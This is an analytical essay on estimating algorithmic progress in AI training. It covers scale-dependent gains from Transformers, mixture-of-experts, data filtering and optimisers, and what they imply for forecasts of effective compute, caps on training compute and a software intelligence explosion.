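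Researchers shouldn't average the rows, because they measure different things. They also shouldn't apply the correction for selection bias to the reconstructed total, because that correction adjusts a rate inferred from published models, whereas the gains in the reconstruction come from experiments and from comparisons in other work. Researchers who use both methods should report the corrected trend and the reconstruction as separate estimates of progress along the frontier, along with any gap between them.

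## Judging whether the correction holds at frontier scale

The corrected estimates come from experiments on very small models, but forecasters mostly want to apply them to very large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest pre-training runs near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, citing a 2025 document from xAI. Runs in late 2026 may well be larger, and the paper cites a forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

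| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations of single components | 1.6 × 10^15 | 300 billion |
| Largest LSTM in the scaling experiments | About 10^17 | 5 billion |
| Largest runs with old and new recipes and data | 10^19 | 50 million |
| End point of the historical reconstruction, 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 38,000 |

The reconstructed total of 3,360× already depends on extrapolating from about 10^17 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That end point comes from a trend line through notable models and is well below the largest training runs of its time. GPT-3 had used about 25 times as much compute in 2020. Applying the same curves to today's largest models requires extrapolating by a further factor of 38,000.

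Extrapolating the formula to 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the published curves gives the 2017-style Transformer a gain of about 42,000× over the LSTM, so an LSTM would need 2 × 10^31 FLOP to match it. Nobody can test that, and the figure is meaningless if either curve departs from its fitted trend before those budgets.

### How sensitive the total is to the exponents

Gundlach and colleagues calculated in two ways how the 3,360× figure would change if the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger than they measured.

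| Gap between the exponents | Total, curves anchored at 10^16 FLOP | Total, only the exponent changes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% smaller | 485× | 17× |
| As measured | 3,360× | 3,360× |
| 25% larger | 35,860× | 2.16 million× |

Anchoring keeps the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changes only how steeply the curve falls from there. The last column instead fixes the coefficient A, the excess loss the line would predict at 1 FLOP, so the line pivots around a point 16 orders of magnitude below the smallest run in the fit.

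The published coefficients roughly reproduce both ranges if only the LSTM's exponent changes, from 0.067 to about 0.0735 or 0.0605. Without anchoring, the resulting lines give an LSTM loss of 4.55 or 6.17 at 10^16 FLOP, compared with the fitted value of 5.26. The experiments therefore rule out both lines, along with the extremes of 17× and 2.16 million×.

The anchored range is more realistic, but it is still wide. On the anchored lines, an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP would have an excess loss only 1.5% above or below the fitted value. An error of that size at the upper end of the LSTM's range could change the estimate from 3,360× to 485× or 35,860×. The effect is large because the LSTM fit covers only about a tenfold range of compute. To find how much compute an LSTM would need to match the 2023 Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues extend its line to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 million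 times beyond its largest run.

Varying the LSTM's exponent by its published margin of error, ±0.001, gives a much narrower range of about 2,400× to 4,700× with anchoring. But that margin covers only the scatter around the fitted line, and many of the points are successive moments in the same few training runs, so they aren't independent measurements. If the largest LSTMs were slightly mistuned, all the points from those runs would shift together, and they could fit a line with the wrong slope just as closely.

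The 25% error is only an illustration, and the real error could be larger. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiment, the Transformer's exponent was 18% higher than the LSTM's, compared with 33% for the 2017-style Transformer here. The irreducible loss matters less if both algorithms share it. Lowering it from 1.9 to 1.7 and redrawing both lines through the fitted losses at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP reduces the Transformer's gain at the 2023 budget from about 1,400× to 1,100×.

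Over ten years, the range of 485× to 35,860× works out to a narrower 1.9× to 2.9× a year. But the uncertainty grows with compute. The two ends of the anchored range differ by a factor of 74 at 2023 compute levels, and the same difference in the exponent would make them differ by a factor of roughly 1,400 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### How a revision halved the total

The first version of the study, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930×, which Gundlach and colleagues repeat in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both versions multiply the same three factors, and only the gain from switching to Transformers changed.

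| | November 2025 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the largest LSTM | 11.2 million | 20.5 million |
| Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| The same at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 725× | 352× |
| Total for 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |

Between the paper's first version and its latest, the gains within or close to the range of the experiments rose, while the extrapolated gain fell by half. In the first version, the modern Transformer's advantage grew 4.1-fold between losses of 5.3 and 4.4; in the latest, it grew 3.7-fold. That small difference compounds when extrapolated over the remaining orders of magnitude.

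Gundlach and colleagues also tuned the learning rate more thoroughly in the latest version, at 11 model sizes instead of at least four. Because they changed the range of LSTM sizes too, comparing the two versions can't show which change mattered more. With anchoring, changing the LSTM's exponent by about 0.002 would halve the total. That change is twice the published margin of error, so ordinary improvements to an experiment can move the result outside its statistical interval.

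### Mixture-of-experts: a gain that grows

The reconstruction gives mixture-of-experts a gain of 2× at every scale. But *Towards Greater Leverage*, by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that the gain grows as a power of the compute budget. The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Besides compute, the most important factor was the share of experts that the model uses for each token, with smaller shares giving larger gains.

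The researchers first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size change with compute, using runs of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At large budgets, mixture-of-experts models needed much bigger batches than ordinary models, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. Using an ordinary model's settings would have put the mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage that grew with scale.

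The team used the fitted formula to predict that a mixture-of-experts model using 3.1% of its experts at a time would be more than seven times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this by training one model of each kind on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters and used 0.85 billion of them per token, while the ordinary model had 6.1 billion. The runs took about 5 × 10^21 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, respectively, by the usual approximation. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

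A successful prediction of a larger run is much better evidence than a good fit to small ones. But a single pair of models tests the size of the gain at only one compute budget, not how fast the gain grows with compute. The ordinary model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, far more than the common ratio of 20. A larger ordinary model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute.

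The 20× gain at 10^20 FLOP that Forethought cites comes from another study, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, but this one reports a gain almost three times as large at a hundredth of the compute. The growth is therefore better established than the size of the gain. The gain also depends heavily on the model's design. DeepSeekMoE, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token, performs about as well as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, a gain of about 2.5×.

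### Data filtering: a gain that shrinks

Much of the gain that Patel and Han measured from better data comes from stricter filtering of web text. Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often passing through the same text many times, and looked for the lowest loss that each version could give with any amount of compute.

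A 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely ever to close the gap. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with randomly shuffled words. These made the smallest model worse, but most of the mixtures improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training. Testing only the smallest model would have given the wrong direction for the effect.

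The larger the sample, the more passes a model needs before unfiltered text beats filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text beat text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard recipe. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite. They expect filtering to stay important as long as compute is the main constraint.

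The gain from filtering probably shrinks with scale, but it may not have disappeared at today's frontier. The 10^30 figure is an extrapolation to a pool of text 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments. Mohri and colleagues calculated it twice, first assuming 600 tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes through the data. The results agree, but both rely on the same measured crossovers.

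Their experiments also measure loss, whereas Patel and Han used benchmark scores. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding that a quality filter can improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. These curves therefore don't give the value of Patel and Han's 12.0× at frontier scale.

### Optimisers: a gain that may have shrunk because of tuning

Unlike AdamW, newer optimisers such as Muon calculate the update for a whole matrix of parameters together. Wen and colleagues found that their advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4× in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. Training each of the largest models on 193 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At that size, the average benchmark score was 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

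Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues. They set the learning rate by a rule based on the shape of each layer, and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. Muon and two similar optimisers then kept an advantage of around 1.4× at every size. When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate and weight decay constant across sizes, the advantage quickly disappeared. Using scaling rules that work well for AdamW reduced Muon's gain to less than 1.1× at the largest size.

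Wen and colleagues tuned their models with unusual care, but a full search at 1.2 billion parameters took too much compute to run for every optimiser. They predicted the best settings from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the predicted settings for Muon were slightly worse than the best ones, its gain would seem to shrink at this size. Wen and colleagues also used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens, more than three times as large as Qiu and colleagues', and trained some models for much longer relative to their size.

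*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of the first study's four authors, further supports the tuning explanation. It links the shrinking gains to the standard practice of keeping weight decay constant. Its alternative, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it. In models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball needed the equivalent of 20% to 30% fewer training tokens than optimisers with weight decay, by the paper's measure of speedup.

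A small tuning error matters because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute, which is as large as the whole gain in dispute. Thorough tuning also takes a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used about 30,000 GPU-hours to train 2,900 models, and its main tuning covered only models with 124 million and 720 million parameters.

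None of these studies goes far beyond 10^21 FLOP, so the gain at the frontier remains unknown. Developers have used Muon to train trillion-parameter models, which shows that it works at that size, but not how much compute it saves. Other gains, such as the speedrun's learning-rate adjustment for a 124-million-parameter model, may not extend to other sizes.

### Why Kaplan's small models gave the wrong rule

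A scaling law for a single algorithm can also mislead. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, but the correct rate is about C^0.5. Gundlach and colleagues, citing work by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, attribute the error to small models, parameter counts that left out the embedding table (the stored vectors for the vocabulary), and a warm-up period of constant length.

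When a developer makes a Transformer wider and deeper in proportion, the number of parameters in its layers grows with the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only linearly with it. This happens, for example, in a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width that is always 64 times its number of layers.

| Width | Parameters in the layers | Parameters in the table | Total |
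|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1 million | 12.9 million | 16 million |
| 1,024 | 201 million | 51 million | 253 million |
| 4,096 | 12.9 billion | 206 million | 13.1 billion |

The number of layer parameters grows 64-fold at each step, while the total grows only 16-fold at the first step and 52-fold at the second. A researcher who counts only layer parameters will therefore overestimate how fast small models grow, and the fitted rule will allocate too much of each increase in compute to model size.

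Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula can be used to estimate how large this error could be. In the formula, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α + β)), or C^0.45 with their published constants. If the table made up almost the whole model, the total parameter count would grow only as the cube root of the parameters in the layers, so the researcher would in effect be using α/3 instead of α. If the compute estimate also left out the table, the rule would become C^0.71. That is close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73, although real models aren't this extreme and the other causes also contributed.

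Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. If it always lasts the same number of steps, it takes up a much larger share of a short run than of a long one. Small models then need extra tokens to make up for the slow start, so the fit overstates how much data small budgets need. This makes the need for data appear to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the rule again favours larger models.

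A good fit to small models did not reveal the error. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs, which consist mostly of an embedding table, are in the same risky size range. The researchers avoided Kaplan and colleagues' counting error by counting operations directly with profiling software, but larger LSTMs may still follow a different trend.

### What the experiments leave out

All the curves in the correction describe pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That move came after the 2012–2023 period they study, so their total excludes it.

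Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a large model and a small one each make 16 attempts at every problem. If the large model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it will solve about 81% of the problems at least once. If the small model has a 0.1% chance, it will solve fewer than 2%, and most of the compute spent on it will produce no learning. The same method can therefore be nearly useless for a small model and very effective for a large one.

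Forethought thinks gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale. It notes reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. It knows of no study that plots these gains against compute as clearly as studies of pre-training do. Such an experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training that also affect the result. Reinforcement learning may also help most on tasks unlike those in training, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure that.

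Other methods raise questions about what counts as training compute:

- With distillation, the larger model has a cost too. If the small model takes 5 units of compute to reach a performance that would otherwise take 50, the gain is 10×. If the large model took 1,000 units to train and has no other use, the method costs far more than it saves.
- Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written, raises the same question about the model that wrote it. It may also change how much filtering helps. Mohri and colleagues suggest that it could act like extra high-quality text, so that unfiltered web text would become worthwhile only at an even larger budget.
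- Extra computation at inference improves answers without changing training compute at all. A measure based only on training would count the whole improvement as a gain and ignore the higher cost of every answer.

Large training runs also depend on methods for dividing the work among thousands of chips. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure the value of these methods, because frontier models can't be trained without them and models small enough for one chip don't benefit from them.

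### Tests for a claim about larger models

Anyone who wants to apply a small-scale gain to a larger model can check four things.

1. The researchers measured the gain at several compute budgets. Two points always fit a straight line, so they need at least three to see a bend, and preferably budgets that span several orders of magnitude. Sizes at which the embedding table dominates should carry less weight.

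2. They predicted the result of a larger run before training it. The Ling team did this for mixture-of-experts. For the LSTM, the published fit predicts a loss of about 4.02 at 10^19 FLOP, while the anchored lines behind the totals of 485× and 35,860× predict about 3.92 and 4.11. One well-tuned LSTM at that budget could therefore narrow the range considerably. The final run would take no more compute than one of Patel and Han's largest, although tuning would add to the cost.

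3. They tuned both algorithms at every size, or used a rule for scaling the settings and checked it at the largest size. A useful check is to double and halve the main settings there, as Qiu and colleagues did for all their optimisers. If either change lowers the loss, the comparison isn't ready to extrapolate.

4. They state the range over which the result is valid, separately for each algorithm. For the LSTM, the measured range is roughly 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP. A gain at 10^19 FLOP is a prediction that someone could test cheaply, the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, and a figure for the frontier of 2026 is a hypothetical scenario.

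## Using the corrected estimate in a forecast

Forecasters often multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective compute", the compute that an older algorithm would need to match a new model. If compute grows 4.1× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows about 12×. This calculation treats the two rates as independent. If efficiency gains depend on scale, part of the 3× exists only because compute grew, so a forecaster who assumes a different path for compute also has to change the efficiency rate.

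### An illustrative example

Suppose that efficiency has improved 3× a year while compute grew 4.1× a year, and that efficiency would have improved 1.6× a year with compute fixed, roughly the rate that small experiments imply at 10^18 FLOP. Assume for now that growth in compute accounts for the rest of the improvement. These round numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

If compute grows by a factor k each year, then

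efficiency growth = 1.6 × k^e

The exponent e has to give 3× when k is 4.1, so e = ln(3/1.6) / ln(4.1), or about 0.45.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency gain over four years | Effective compute over four years | The same, if efficiency always grew 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 3.0× | 81× | about 23,000× | about 23,000× |
| 2× | 2.2× | 23× | about 360× | about 1,300× |
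| None | 1.6× | 6.6× | 6.6× | 81× |

A forecaster who assumes a constant rate of 3× would overstate effective compute by a factor of 3.6 if compute growth fell to 2×, and by a factor of 12 if compute growth stopped.

The annual rate of 1.6× may still be too high, since it includes the move to the Transformer. Without that move, the rate falls to about 1.3×, which would give only a 2.9× gain over four years. Nobody has measured either rate at the frontier.

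The 3× figure is relative to older algorithms. Forecasters who instead start from a scaling curve for today's models and predict the effect of more compute should use 1.6×, even if compute keeps growing, because the steepness of that curve already includes the rest of the 3× gain.

### If something else explains the gap

Growth in compute may not explain the whole difference between 3× and 1.6×. The next table shows the yearly efficiency rate under other explanations.

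| Explanation for the gap | Compute grows 4.1× | Compute grows 2× | Compute stops growing | Four years without compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 3.0× | 2.2× | 1.6× | 6.6× |
| Better data or post-training that doesn't depend on compute | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 81× |
| Half of each, in logarithms | 3.0× | 2.6× | 2.2× | 23× |
| Selection bias in the 3× | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× | 6.6× |

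The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues fits the third row better than the first. In their figures, growing compute multiplies the annual fixed-compute rate by about 1.3, which on a log scale is a little under half of the 1.9× gap in the example.

The second row assumes that developers can keep improving their data at the same pace. Post-training only partly belongs in that row. The 3× from the 2024 trend fit covers only pre-training, so post-training can't explain why experiments measure a lower rate. Post-training could matter for a forecaster who starts from a higher rate that includes all training, such as Anson Ho's 10×. Even then, reinforcement learning may work better in larger models, and any such gain belongs in the first row.

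Correcting for selection bias lowers the forecast even if compute keeps growing. If compute grows 4.1× a year for four years, effective compute would rise about 1,900-fold instead of 23,000-fold. Models could still improve as fast as they have in the past, because selection doesn't change the total improvement in published models. If the fit credited algorithms with some improvement that came from compute, each doubling of compute improves models more than the fit implied, and a halt in compute growth would slow progress more. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, in which case the true rate of algorithmic progress is above 3× a year.

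### When growth in compute slows

Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. One reason is that the advantage of existing algorithms stops growing, as in the example. The other is that an innovation may look modest in a small test, so researchers without large budgets may never notice it.

Whitfill and colleagues also conclude that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress, but for a different reason. In their model, researchers need compute to run experiments, and ideas may get harder to find. The logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. In the example, a fall in yearly compute growth from 4.1× to 2× would lower yearly efficiency growth from 3× to 1.7×, compared with 2.2× under scale dependence. If compute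 stopped growing, efficiency growth would gradually decline towards zero, even if every gain were scale-invariant.

The two mechanisms can operate together, but each could explain the same historical 3×, so a forecaster who applies both in full counts part of the slowdown twice.

Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, AI systems reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continues. They reach an 80% success rate seven years later than they would on that trend. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits progress. In a variant that includes labour, progress would slow less if the number of researchers kept growing.

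Spending does not yet show a sharp slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5× a year. These figures don't measure the size of individual training runs, which can grow at a different rate.

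### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposals for restraining AI would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute. Better algorithms weaken such a cap because they gradually let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses rates of 3× a year for algorithmic progress and 1.3× a year for growth in compute per dollar. At these rates, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.9 each year, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips. If algorithmic progress were 1.6× a year instead, the cost would fall by a factor of only about 2.1 each year.

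A proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters cite the 3× rate of algorithmic progress and also propose restricting research into better algorithms, which they concede is normally a bad idea. In the Forethought notes on scale-dependent algorithms, James Tillman argues that the cap would be more effective than the 3× rate implies. If most algorithmic gains come from scaling up, the cap itself slows algorithmic progress, which weakens the case for restricting research.

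How much weaker depends on the rate. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, 100 times the cap.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis for the rate | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60× | Catch-up estimate from MIRI, weighted mean | 1.1 |
| 16× | The same, median | 1.7 |
| 3× | Trend fit | 4.2 |
| 1.6× | Small experiments at fixed compute | 9.8 |
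| 1.3× | The same, without the move to the Transformer | 17.6 |

The catch-up rates may be the relevant ones for a capability that some developer has already reached, because a cap on training doesn't erase existing models, and developers could still distil them into smaller ones. If no model has the capability yet, the lower rates fit better, but they are still uncertain because 10^24 FLOP is a million times the budget at which researchers estimated the 1.6×. A cap also leaves developers the scale-dependent algorithms that already work at budgets well below it.

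Tillman's argument is a good reason to doubt the 3× estimate but a weak reason to drop restrictions on research, because underestimating progress would do more harm than overestimating it. If regulators plan for 3× and the truth is 1.6×, they restrict some research unnecessarily. If they plan for 1.6× and the truth is 16×, the cap fails within two years. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI recommends a conservative approach because governments may not be able to tell when they have lost the option to restrain AI. He expects that a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

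Scale dependence has the opposite implication for a plan that lets compute grow while slowing research, because good algorithms are easier to spot at larger scales. Tillman's example is AI 2040, a scenario in which the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035 while governments hold back algorithmic progress. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100× instead of 1,000×, and researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. Growth in compute may also make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile.

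### Automated research with a fixed supply of chips

The hardest thing to forecast is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Whether progress accelerates depends largely on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last, while if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

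The estimate of r depends directly on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. They used 1.1, or 3× a year, for software efficiency. For inputs they used about 1.15, a weighted average of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute. The next table repeats the division with other rates of software progress. Automated researchers would add labour but not chips for experiments, so the last column divides r by three, as Ho and Whitfill do under one simple assumption about how labour and compute combine.

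| Software progress per year | r | r with compute for experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Ho's post for Epoch AI gives reasons why r could be higher or lower than existing estimates. If software improves 10× a year, estimates of r based on 3× are too low. Ho says they are several-fold too low, but r depends on the logarithm of the rate, so the increase is about 2.1-fold. However, those estimates also count gains from training larger models as gains from research effort. Training compute would barely grow during a software-only explosion, so r would be lower than history suggests. Overall, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than it seemed before this evidence, but still possible. Ho gives about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. At 1.6× a year, that improvement would take more than 24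 years.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that r would halve if algorithmic progress ran half as fast with training compute held constant, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. But not every published estimate of r should be halved. The median r of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought already includes a factor of 9/16 to allow for fixed hardware, so lowering it to 0.6 would correct for much the same thing twice.

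Tillman thinks scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. Progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than people thought, so it will probably be slower in future too. But the past also becomes a poorer guide. If each level of compute opens up a new pool of algorithms, an explosion that begins when the largest runs use 10^32 FLOP could draw on ideas that don't work at 10^27. This second argument mostly widens the range of possible outcomes. It gives no reason to expect many useful new algorithms at any particular level of compute, and it applies only if compute grows a good deal before research is automated.

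A more direct reply is that automated researchers could find large gains through small experiments. The compute for one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for 50 million runs of 10^19 FLOP, each larger than the run that produced the original base Transformer. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows up in even smaller experiments, so small-scale researchers could have detected the most important scale-dependent gain on record. But other results reverse at larger scale, as those for data filtering do, and a search through millions of small runs would turn up many false leads. Someone would still have to test the best candidates in large runs.

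Better data offers another way around the limit on training compute. Ho suggests that AI systems might drive an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought adds that researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require more data. It expects data quality to become harder to improve once it passes the level of the best human experts, because developers can then no longer get better data from people and existing software. It thinks this would make each step take longer than it otherwise would, perhaps by half, but that each step would still be shorter than the one before.

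Neither reply removes the separate limit on experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard economic formula for combining labour and compute. Under one plausible setting of that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell writes that progress may also depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results.

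### The rates in current reports and models

Official reports still estimate algorithmic progress from trends in published models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) projected 3× a year, or about 27× by the end of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives its older range of 2× to 6× a year alongside growth of about 5× a year in training compute.

Other forecasts multiply the rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines 3× for algorithms with 4.5× for compute to get more than 10× a year. It then multiplies by Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× for post-training, for a total of more than 30×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses about 10× a year for effective compute, which it calls conservative. Hardware and investment account for a factor of about 4×, leaving roughly 2.5× for algorithms.

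These calculations are reasonable as long as compute keeps growing at its past pace, since the observed rate already includes whatever that growth contributed. They would be misleading if compute were capped or scarce. At a fixed-compute rate of 1.6× per year, the 2025 report's 27× over three years would become about 4×. A separate fixed-compute rate matters most for the verification report, which is about what happens when governments restrict compute.

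Gundlach and colleagues single out two forecasting models for assuming smooth efficiency gains at any level of compute: the AI 2027 scenario and GATE, an economic model of AI automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 model, includes compute for experiments and the quality of researchers' judgement, and assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. One of its forecasters lengthens the timeline to allow for data shortages, but expects a faster takeoff because automated researchers could shift to work that needs less compute.

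In February 2026, Ho knew of no model of an intelligence explosion that explicitly treated growth in training compute as a source of software progress. The closest attempts are the 9/16 adjustment, which came from image recognition, and the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which makes progress depend on compute for experiments. Neither uses measurements of how the gain changes with training compute.

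### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment: varying algorithms and data separately, giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones.

Patel and Han have since carried out a version of the first. Their finding that data contributed more than recipes is hard to interpret. Ho and Whitfill wrote that a large role for data could make an explosion less likely, while Ho's later post suggests that data might offer a way around the limit on training compute. Which view is right depends on whether AI systems can improve data without human experts, and an experiment with existing web text can't show that.

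Partial tests of the third proposal include the Ling team's successful prediction for a mixture-of-experts model at about 10^22 FLOP. A full test would require a frontier-scale training run, which few organisations can afford. Epoch AI's page lists no trial of randomised budgets among its work from August 2025 to September 2026.

To settle the dispute over scale, such a trial would need to separate the effect of running more experiments from the effect of running larger ones. If one team gets ten times as much compute as another, it can do both, and a better result wouldn't show which mattered. A third team could get the larger budget but have to keep every run small. The organisers would then retrain all the resulting algorithms at a larger scale. If the third team did as well as the team with the same budget and no size limit, small experiments would be enough to find gains that carry over.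 If it did much worse, the size of training runs would be a constraint on automated research.
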